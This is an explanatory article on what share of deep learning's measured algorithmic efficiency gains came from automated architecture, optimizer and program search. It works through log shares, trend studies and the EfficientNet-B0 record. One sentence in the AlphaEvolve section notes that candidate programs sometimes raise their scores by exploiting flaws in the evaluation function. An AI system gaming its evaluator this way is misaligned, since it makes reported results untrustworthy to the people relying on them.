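# How much of deep learning's measured algorithmic progress came from automated search

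## How efficiency gains are measured and what counts as automated search

Deep learning trains neural networks by running examples through them and adjusting a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until the errors shrink. Researchers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. For example, matching the best image classifier of 2012 now takes far fewer operations than it did then, and much the same is true of language models. Researchers came up with some of the improvements themselves. Others came from automated search, in which a program proposes and tests many candidate designs within a space that people have defined, and keeps the best.

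No published study appears to have directly measured how much algorithmic progress came from automated search, partly because researchers who study efficiency measure total gains. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They named five causes, including architecture search, but did not estimate how much each contributed. They wrote that a more thorough study would have removed the features of successful models in controlled tests. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical trend to more than 200 published evaluations, and they warn that such a trend cannot give reliable figures for specific innovations.

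Researchers who run searches tend to report gains on benchmarks (standard tests) they choose, in whatever unit the benchmark uses. The system in *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which uses AI to propose and refine model designs, reached up to 57.28% average accuracy on its development benchmarks, compared with 55.76% for DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture. That gain of about 1.5 percentage points may represent a large saving of computation or a trivial one, depending on how much more training DeltaNet would have needed to match it, which can't be determined from the accuracy figures alone.

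### The parts of a neural network

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using its parameters and passes the result on. Between layers, an activation function applies a simple curve to each number separately. Without it, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single multiplication. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range, which keeps training stable. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. This makes very deep stacks trainable.

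An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters to reduce its errors. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error on the current batch of examples. Adam, a standard choice for language models, adjusts each parameter's step based on that parameter's recent history. The basic step size, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, which is a setting chosen before training starts, like the number of layers.

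Models of text also have to carry information from one word to another. A recurrent network does this by reading the words in order and keeping a running summary. Its most successful version was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control what the summary keeps and drops. With attention, each word instead draws directly on other words in the passage, in proportion to a learned measure of relevance. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on attention and has no running summary, so in training it can process all the words of a passage at once.

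### The compute-equivalent gain

If method A needs C operations to reach some result and method B needs C/f to reach the same result, the compute-equivalent gain of B over A is f. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for techniques that improve a model after its main training. They compare the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the improved model, and the gain is C′/C. In their toy example, the improved model performs as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5.

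Published results often allow only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they relied on published results for Toolformer, a small language model with access to a calculator and a search engine. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on certain factual and mathematical benchmarks, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20-fold. It was lower on others, since compute-equivalent gains always depend on the task.

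An efficiency gain may also be specific to a particular compute budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches the old method on C. The gain is scale-invariant if f hardly changes with C, and one number describes it. Otherwise it is scale-dependent, and a single number means little without the budget at which it was measured. In their small experiments, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that a target as low as AlexNet's accuracy tends to understate progress. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, f is undefined because no amount of compute would be enough.

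Hernandez and Brown measured the computation in one successful training run. They multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images in one pass through the data, and then by the number of passes a network took to match AlexNet. This measure excludes the computation used in development, so it counts what a searched design saves but not what the search used to train the candidates it discarded. It also excludes researchers' failed experiments. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, the measure also misses methods that shorten the running time without changing the number of operations, such as the FlashAttention software.

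### The log share

Dividing a total gain among several components requires one more convention, because gains are usually treated as multiplying. If each component is credited with the operations it saves, its share depends on the order in which the components are applied. Suppose a hypothetical 100x gain consists of factors of 50, 1.6 and 1.25, which together reduce 100 units of operations to 1. Applied first, the factor of 50 reduces the 100 units to 2, which is 98 of the 99 units saved, or 99%. Applied last, after the other two have already reduced the total to 50, it saves only 49 units, or 49%.

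Logarithms remove this dependence, since they turn multiplication into addition. The log share of a component is the logarithm of its own gain divided by the logarithm of the total:

share = log(f) / log(F)

With F = 100, the factor of 50 has a log share of about 85%, the factor of 1.6 about 10% and the factor of 1.25 about 5%. The order of the factors no longer matters, and the shares add up to 100%. Ho and colleagues calculated the transformer's share this way. They estimated its gain at about 7x and the total gain from algorithms over nine years at about 20,000x, so its share is log(7)/log(20,000), or roughly 20%. Their confidence interval for the transformer's gain ran from 3.3x to 45.7x, so with the total held fixed, the share could be from about 12% to 39%.

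The convention fails when gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues estimated separate gains for the step from the LSTM to an early transformer and for several later components. The product of these gains was 21.7x, but when they compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, they measured 7.9x. Dividing the logarithm of each separate gain by the logarithm of 7.9 would give shares that sum to about 149%. They suggest that swapping in one old part at a time exaggerates what each new part contributes because components are suited to one another, just as a Model T engine would work worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Dividing such a joint gain requires an attribution rule, which specifies how to assign the overlap among components.

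### How an automated search works

The best-developed kind of automated search is neural architecture search, which looks for the structure of a network. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), describes it in terms of a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate. The search space is the set of all designs the program may choose, and the strategy proposes designs from it. Training each proposal in full would take too much compute, so the program estimates its quality with a less compute-intensive method. It uses the estimate to guide the next proposal and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The goal is to find the architecture with the lowest error on validation data (examples kept out of training) once its parameters have been fitted to the training data.

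A small search space built on many hand-picked decisions makes good designs easy to find, while a large space of primitive building blocks takes longer to search but leaves room for designs that nobody expected. Most popular spaces draw heavily on earlier human work. According to White and colleagues, NAS-Bench-101, which has 423,624 architectures, was inspired by two human-designed networks, ResNet and Inception. The NASNet space contains about 10^35 architectures, but the program chooses only the inside of two small modules, or cells. People fixed the outer skeleton in which copies of the cells repeat, and the idea of repeating a module also came from human designs.

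Searches can use less compute by testing candidate designs in a reduced form. A table of searches in *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2021) includes shorter training, smaller models, smaller datasets and weight sharing, in which candidates reuse one another's parameters so that none has to train from scratch. People choose the test, and the design that does best in it may not be the best at full size.

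Forms of search differ in what proposes the candidates. In reinforcement learning, the proposer is a learning program that receives a reward for good proposals. Zoph and Le made this approach famous in 2016, using a recurrent network as the proposer. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) recounts that their search matched hand-designed architectures but required a very large amount of computation. People supply the set of choices and define the reward. The same technique works on smaller parts of a network, and a 2017 search over activation functions produced Swish.

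Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes small random changes to the better ones and discards the worse. Researchers were evolving the wiring of small networks this way long before deep learning. People supply the search space, the list of permitted changes and the test for comparing candidates. Dong and colleagues list one search by reinforcement learning and a later one by evolution over the same NASNet space, so the human contribution to the space was identical and only the method of proposing candidates changed.

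In program search, a candidate is a short program or formula assembled from elementary operations, such as addition, multiplication and square roots, rather than from ready-made layers. A search of this kind produced the Lion optimizer. Program search also often uses evolution to propose candidates. People supply the elementary operations, a small training task that scores the candidates and usually a working program to start from.

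In the newest form of automated search, a language model writes the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models directly edit an algorithm's code. The system keeps a population of programs, much as ordinary evolutionary search does, but its edits draw on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the user (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). In the simplest use, the user writes a description of the problem, a naive first program and an evaluation function that the system cannot alter (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The evaluation function needs care because candidate programs sometimes raise their score by exploiting its flaws. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) starts from a smaller version of this loop, a prototype by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy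 in which a language model edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, and keeps or reverts the edit based on the validation score.

Language models can also do some of the design work that people used to do. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model drafts an architecture and breaks it down into a search space, which a conventional search program explores. People still choose the task and the measure of success. But the model learned from human papers and code, so a good proposal may reproduce a published idea, and the designer of that idea then deserves some credit for the result.

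### Three senses of "found by search"

A component can be "found by search" in three senses. The search may have produced a *new form*, such as a formula or wiring pattern that nobody had written down before. It may have produced a *selected form* by choosing and arranging parts people already knew, for example by putting a wide filter in one layer and a narrow one in the next. In the weakest sense, people had fixed the form and the search only *tuned settings*, such as finding a good learning rate or number of layers.

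The boundaries between these senses of automated search are unclear. White and colleagues class some methods as architecture search even though the methods vary only a network's overall dimensions, not its wiring or operations, and they concede in a footnote that such methods may strictly be hyperparameter tuning. In the usual terms, a searched component is a part whose published form came out of an automated search, while a part that researchers proposed is a human-designed component even if a machine later tuned its settings. Anyone who uses the weakest sense of automated search will credit it with more of the progress.

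Experiments can sometimes separate the effect of a program's structure from that of its numerical settings. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four search systems guided by language models. They took 36 unfinished programs from these runs, froze the structure of each, and let an ordinary tuning method try 24 combinations of settings for each program. Tuning alone improved 22 of the 36. In 15 cases, they could compare the tuned program with the best one the full search eventually found, and the tuned program was at least as good in 13. Plain tuning could therefore have achieved much of what those searches gained late in the run. The tasks in this test were mathematical constructions such as packing circles, so the proportions may not carry over to neural networks, though the method could.

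Sorting individual changes by type is harder. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every edit in the recorded runs with one or more of nine types, including architectural change and hyperparameter tuning. Two thirds of the edits received at least two labels, and the most common combinations paired tuning with another type.

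## Estimates of total efficiency gains over time

The denominator of a log share is a total gain, and most available totals come from trend studies. In a trend study, researchers collect published models, record each one's size, date and performance, and fit a formula with terms for size and date to the whole collection. If newer models tend to beat older ones of the same size, the date term is positive, and the researchers interpret it as algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown instead retrained old models to get their 44-fold result for images.

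### The language model trend

Ho and colleagues measured performance by loss, which is higher when a language model gives a lower probability to the text that actually comes next. They used two collections of Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English, because researchers had reported results on them for many years. Of more than 400 models in their data, about 231 had all the necessary details, and the main analysis included at most three from any one paper.

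They started from a scaling law (a formula for how loss falls as training grows) that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

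Next, Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and that this advantage grows exponentially with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

If α′ were 0.5, a 2020 model with 1 billion parameters would perform like a 2018 model with 2.7 billion. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the formula that they fitted:

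L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The fit yields α, β, α_year and β_year. The rate of progress for data is β′ = β_year/β, and the rate for parameters is α_year/α. Because each rate is a quotient, an error in the exponent for size (α or β) causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

The last step converts the rates into a halving time for computation. Effective data doubles every T_D = ln 2 × β/β_year years, and effective parameters double every T_N = ln 2 × α/α_year years. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add, and 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For instance, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

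Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Most versions omitted E, whose value the data could not determine. They preferred a version with separate values of A and B for each benchmark but the same exponents and rates of progress across benchmarks. That version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

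The interval also differs between versions of the paper. The 2024 preprint rounds it to 5 to 14 months at 95% confidence. The NeurIPS version by Ho and colleagues still puts the halving time at about 8 months, but its 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI review of such estimates by Anson Ho, the study's first author, lists the result as 3x a year with a range of 1.5x to 64x. This is the NeurIPS interval in annual terms, though the review labels it 95%. Ho explains that he and his colleagues recalculated the interval on updated data.

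### Where the 22,000x comes from

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that advances in pretraining algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. The physical compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period. The product is a 22 billion-fold increase in effective compute, and algorithms account for about 42% of it on a log scale.

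The total is very sensitive to the halving time because errors compound. Nine years at 8.4 months per halving gives about 7,400x, and reaching 22,000x requires a halving time of about 7.5 months. Across the preprint's 95% interval, the nine-year total would range from about 190x at 14.3 months per halving to 17 million x at 4.5 months.

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000x gain. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000x in their data, although they would not expect to, since early researchers rarely trained with very large amounts of compute. They also warn that some gains probably depend on scale, so the estimate does not mean that a modern method could match a 2014-style model of any size with 1/22,000 of its compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested components in small models and could account for less than 100x in total at low compute, even after adding gains from the wider literature.

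### Image models and the Shapley split

For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a similar formula to accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They modelled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. The model lets both quantities grow with the date. They found that effective compute doubled every 8.95 months (95% interval 3.55 to 25.4 months), but found no clear effect of the date on effective data.

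At that rate, seven years of progress would be about 670x, far more than Hernandez and Brown's 44x for 2012 to 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the gap. Hernandez and Brown reran old designs with modern software libraries, which may have made those designs look better than they were at the time. They also used a low target, AlexNet's accuracy. When Erdil and Besiroglu applied the threshold method to predictions from their own fitted model, the halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%.

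Erdil and Besiroglu then asked how much of the improvement between two particular models came from compute, from data and from algorithms. When the factors are changed one at a time, each factor's measured contribution depends on the order. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. If compute is raised first, it adds 12 points and the algorithms add 8. If the algorithms are updated first, they add 14 points and compute adds 6. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all the orders, which gives algorithms 11 points and compute 9. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average.

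By this method, algorithms account for between 25% and 71% of the improvement, depending on the pair of models. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network, algorithms account for 65% and compute for the other 35%, because the amount of data did not change. Between ResNeXt-101 and the later BiT-L, which used far more images, algorithms account for only 25%. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to language models and found that algorithms account for 5% to 40%. For the step from the first transformer in their data to GPT-3, the share is about 7%. These percentages are shares of a performance improvement that includes the effect of bigger budgets, so they measure something different from the log share, which divides only the algorithmic gain.

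Erdil and Besiroglu excluded every model that involved neural architecture search from their image study, reasoning that such models probably scale differently. The networks most clearly produced by automated search therefore did not contribute to the trend. Dividing a searched network's gain by the study's total would compare it with a trend fitted to other models.

### What the date term contains

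The date term in these formulas picks up every difference between older and newer models that parameters, data and compute do not explain. Ho and colleagues' data describe each model by its date, size, dataset size and loss. If those values stayed the same, the fitted trend would be identical whether automated search or people had produced every improvement after 2012. Larger samples would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not show how much of the progress came from automated search.

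The date term includes some effects that are not algorithmic. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better data from better use of data, and that researchers may have gradually adopted more favourable ways of running the tests. Algorithms also improved as budgets grew, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more serious problem. Ho and colleagues' formula gives every laboratory in a given year the same quality of algorithms, but some laboratories are ahead of others, and each chooses how much to train partly according to how good its algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the largest datasets, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of their algorithms to the data, making β too high and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β,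 too low. If laboratories with better algorithms instead use smaller datasets, because they already lead the field without larger ones, β will be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

Whitfill points to one sign that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments, in which the algorithm stays fixed while the data grows, put β at about 0.37, whereas their fit puts it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Because the rate is in an exponent, correcting it would reduce 22,000x over nine years to about 3x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill's simulation, which uses the real dates and dataset sizes from their study,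 shows that the fit can err in either direction. With true progress set at 45% a year, the fit returned 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ. In Epoch AI's review, Ho described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Trend estimates can also count increases in scale as algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) supposes that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. If everyone adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only enlarged it, a trend study would still record an extra 10x of algorithmic progress by 2025, although nobody had improved an algorithm after 2018. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the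 assumption that gains are scale-invariant as a weakness of current data and calls for estimates at several scales.

Byrnes, who says that he is not an expert on training language models, sorts what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds:

- improvements to the learning algorithm itself, such as architectures and optimizers
- methods that make long inputs practical
- engineering for particular hardware, which has a ceiling because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity
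- better training data
- changes such as training on human feedback, which add abilities that a saving in compute does not capture

Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and data, come to less than 10x. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small open language model that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the training cost. He finds it plausible that 6x of this came from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x, and on a log scale learning algorithms account for 35% of it and data for 45%. Byrnes offers these factors as an illustration, and nobody has measured them separately. Most of the commonly discussed components found by automated search, including activation functions and optimizers,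 belong in the learning algorithm category.

### Newer estimates from capability tests

More recent estimates use tests of what models can do. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is an S-shaped function of α(C − D) and equals 50% when C = D. Newer models can therefore be compared with older ones even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, and the fit was poorer for models that specialise in, for example, coding.

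They combined this scale with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6x a year, ranging from 2x to 50x across model families. A simpler regression gave 20x a year, and direct comparisons of pairs of models gave about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x. These figures include some of the gains from post-training, the training that follows the main run, which the 2024 study excluded.

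*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the highest figures. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability level falls once another developer has reached it. For each level on a public capability index, the study fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median trend was a 16x drop in compute per year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement was about 60x. MIRI expected a 20x drop over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

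Such lines often rest on a handful of models. In an extreme case from Ho's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about one-fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times. Catching up is also easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. One reply to MIRI's post on the LessWrong forum called MIRI's figure an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress.

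Ho's best guess for recent efficiency gains, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He doubts that algorithms alone could produce so much. At 10x a year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that.

### The part that comes from data

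Better training data is one possible explanation for the gap. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued from experience, without detailed evidence, that forecasters should split the progress not explained by compute into algorithms and data. Epoch AI now tracks these gains as software progress, which includes improvements in data quality.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to compare the gains from better training data and better recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the texts ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and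 text at budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a 12.0x gain and six years of better recipes gave 3.7x.

Multiplying the separate gains from recipes and data gives about 44x, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. On a log scale, recipes account for about 48% of that 15x if they are credited with their whole gain first, and about 8% if data is credited first. Benchmark scores were close to additive, with separate effects of recipe and data explaining 88% of the variance, but additive scores do not guarantee that compute savings multiply.

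The experiment used only about a millionth of the compute of a frontier model in 2024. Patel and Han point out that small models may benefit more from filtered data because they have less capacity to waste, and that many improvements to models matter mainly because they make very large runs possible. They also did only limited tuning of the learning rate, so the true uncertainty in the 3.7x is wider than their error bars. Their benchmarks favor data chosen for knowledge and reasoning, whereas Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia, where the same filtering might help less. Their split therefore cannot be applied to the 22,000x, but it does show that data can make up a large part of a gain that people call algorithmic. The recipe side, which had a much smaller gain, includes SwiGLU, a type of layer that uses Swish, a function found by automated search.

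The table converts the main estimates to gains per year.

| Study | What it covers | Gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | about 2.5x | 1.4x to 10x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models, mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catching up to earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | none for this figure |
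| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

### How the total changes a component's share

Take a hypothetical component that saves 1.2x, a modest but useful gain. Its log share under three different totals is:

log(1.2) / log(100) = 4.0%

log(1.2) / log(3,000) = 2.3%

log(1.2) / log(22,000) = 1.8%

The 100x total is roughly the most that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at small scale, 3,000x is close to the 3,360x reconstructed from component tests, and 22,000x is the extrapolated trend. The largest total is 220 times the smallest, but the share changes only by a factor of about 2.2 because it is calculated from logarithms. Even the ends of the preprint's 95% interval, 190x and 17 million x, give shares of 3.5% and 1.1%. Uncertainty about the trend therefore has a limited effect on the estimated share of any one component, provided that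 the total is large.

The share is much more sensitive when the total is small. The same component's share would be 14% of Patel and Han's 3.7x for recipes, and about 16% of the 3x that follows from Whitfill's first-pass correction. The gain and the total also have to refer to the same compute budget, and including better data in the total lowers the share of every change to the model.

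## The training-cost record for image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Unlike Erdil and Besiroglu's image trend, Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold result includes a network found by architecture search. This network, EfficientNet-B0, is the last in their series, and its improvement over the previous network gives a first estimate of how much of the gain came from automated search.

### How the series was built

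Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of 15 networks, including AlexNet, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. The target for each network was the accuracy of their AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs.

Most of the training settings came from the examples supplied with the deep learning library PyTorch, which used SGD on 256 images at a time for 90 epochs (passes through the data). Hernandez and Brown did little tuning, but replacing a learning rate that dropped tenfold at intervals with one that fell smoothly often raised measured efficiency 2x to 4x, although final accuracy hardly changed. With the stepped schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, right after the first drop. With the smooth one, they reached it much sooner. AlexNet alone kept the stepped schedule of its original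 paper.

Six networks held the record at some point. The last column gives each step's log share of the total gain.

| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Billion operations per image | Total (10^15 operations) | Gain over AlexNet | Log share of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1x | |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3x | 38.7% |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11x | 24.8% |
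| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21x | 16.4% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25x | 4.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44x | 15.5% |

The paper labels these totals as teraflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^16 operations), but the arithmetic works only if the unit is 10^15 operations. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, published a companion post with the series in true teraflop/s-days, from 3.1 for AlexNet to 0.069 for EfficientNet-B0. The totals are three times the product of epochs, images and operations per image, presumably because training adds a backward pass, which is used to work out the adjustments to the network and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Neither the choice of unit nor the factor of three changes the ratios between networks.

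Networks set the record by training for fewer epochs or by using fewer operations per image. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed only 8 epochs. ShuffleNet needed 24 epochs, more than either GoogLeNet or MobileNet, but set the record because it used so few operations per image. People designed the first five networks in the table, so only the last one could include a component found by automated search.

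### What EfficientNet-B0 is made of

EfficientNet-B0 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect the same pattern anywhere. Each layer produces a stack of maps, called channels, that record where its patterns occur.

People designed the main building block, the inverted residual, which Sandler, Howard and colleagues proposed in *MobileNetV2* (2018). It expands a thin layer into one with many channels, filters each channel separately, and shrinks the result to a thin layer again. Filtering channels separately takes far fewer operations than filtering across all of them at once. The residual connection joins the thin layers, and Sandler and colleagues removed the activation function from those layers because it reduced the network's ability to represent information.

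Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, then built a search space around that network. Sandler and Howard were among the authors of both papers. The program divides the network into stages and makes a few choices for each one:

- the type of convolution, with the inverted residual block as one option
- filters 3 or 5 pixels wide
- whether to include squeeze-and-excitation, a human-designed part that rescales each channel using a summary of the whole image
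- the kind of skip connection
- 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times as many channels as MobileNetV2
- the same number of layers as MobileNetV2, one more or one fewer

This gives about 10^13 possible networks. A recurrent network proposed candidates and learned from a reward, as in Zoph and Le's search. About 8,000 candidates were each trained on ImageNet for five epochs, and 15 of the best were then trained in full.

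Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, reused this space with a different reward. *MnasNet* had measured speed on a phone, while Tan and Le counted operations:

reward = accuracy × (operations / T)^(−0.07)

T is the target of 400 million operations per image. Doubling a candidate's operations multiplies its reward by about 0.95, so its accuracy must be about 5% higher, in relative terms, to score the same. The winner, EfficientNet-B0, has 16 layers in seven stages between an ordinary first layer and a standard output stage, all of them inverted residual blocks with squeeze-and-excitation. The search chose 5-pixel filters for three stages and 3-pixel filters for the other four, and it set the numbers of layers and channels. By the earlier distinction, EfficientNet-B0 is a selected form.

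The paper's best-known idea is a rule for enlarging a network. It increases the number of layers (depth), the number of channels (width) and the size of the input image (resolution) together:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, with α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

Tan and Le wrote the scaling formula themselves. Automated search, in the weakest sense of tuning settings, chose only the constants. A small grid search, which tries a list of values in turn, set α, β and γ to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15. Doubling the depth doubles the operations, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples them, so with these constants each unit of φ roughly doubles the total. The rule also improves networks designed by people. ResNet-50 enlarged with it to about 16 billion operations reached 78.8% accuracy, against 78.1% for the best result from enlarging one dimension alone. (This and the accuracies below are top-1,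 which counts only the network's first guess.) EfficientNet-B0 is the base network before any enlargement, so the scaling rule contributed nothing to the 44x.

The training recipe also contributed to EfficientNet's gains. Tan and Le used the Swish activation, which came from an earlier search, and AutoAugment, a set of image distortions that a program selected. They also used the RMSProp optimizer and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, both designed by people. They credit the EfficientNet family's gains jointly to architecture, scaling and customized training settings, and did not separate their effects for the base network.

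### The searched share of the 44x

If search receives credit for the whole of the last step, its share is:

log(10.8/6.0) / log(44) = log(1.8) / log(44) ≈ 15.5%

This compares EfficientNet-B0 with the best human design that Hernandez and Brown had measured. But EfficientNet-B0 borrows its block from MobileNetV2, which needed 20.2 × 10^15 operations to match AlexNet. Relative to MobileNetV2, the gain is 3.4x and automated search's share of the progress is about 32%. MobileNetV2 never held the record, because ShuffleNet had already matched AlexNet with 12.9 × 10^15 operations.

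The 32% log share measures the gain over the network that supplied the search's main ingredient, while the 15.5% measures the gain over the best earlier result. The lower figure is the better guide to the search's share of total progress, since people had already reached 25x without it. The 32% figure would credit the search with some of the gains that the ShuffleNets had already made.

Both figures count everything that changed at that step as search. *MnasNet* gives some evidence of what search alone contributed. On a phone, MobileNetV2 took 75 milliseconds per image, with a published accuracy of 72.0%. A searched network without squeeze-and-excitation reached 74.5% in 77 milliseconds, and one with it reached 75.2% in 78. So most of the improvement did not depend on squeeze-and-excitation, though some of it may have come from different training settings. Tan, Chen and colleagues also built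 networks that repeated a single type of layer. The most accurate of these scored 75.6% but took 146 milliseconds, so the searched mixture of layers ran almost twice as fast for nearly the same accuracy.

By published counts, the double-width ShuffleNet v2 uses 597 million operations per image and reaches 75.4% accuracy, while one of the MnasNet models uses 340 million and reaches 75.6%. That is a reduction of about 1.8x, the same as in the last step of the record. The agreement is partly luck, because the counts don't include the number of training epochs and each group used its own training recipe.

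Automated search did not reliably produce such savings. *MnasNet* includes four earlier searched networks in its comparison, NASNet-A, AmoebaNet-A, PNASNet and DARTS, which reached 73.1% to 74.5% accuracy with 555 to 595 million operations per image. Both the double-width ShuffleNet v2 and an enlarged MobileNetV2 (74.7% at 585 million) were more accurate. The earlier searches did better among much larger networks, where NASNet-A matched the human-designed SENet's 82.7% with 24 billion operations per image instead of 42 billion. Hernandez and Brown tested none of these four searched networks.

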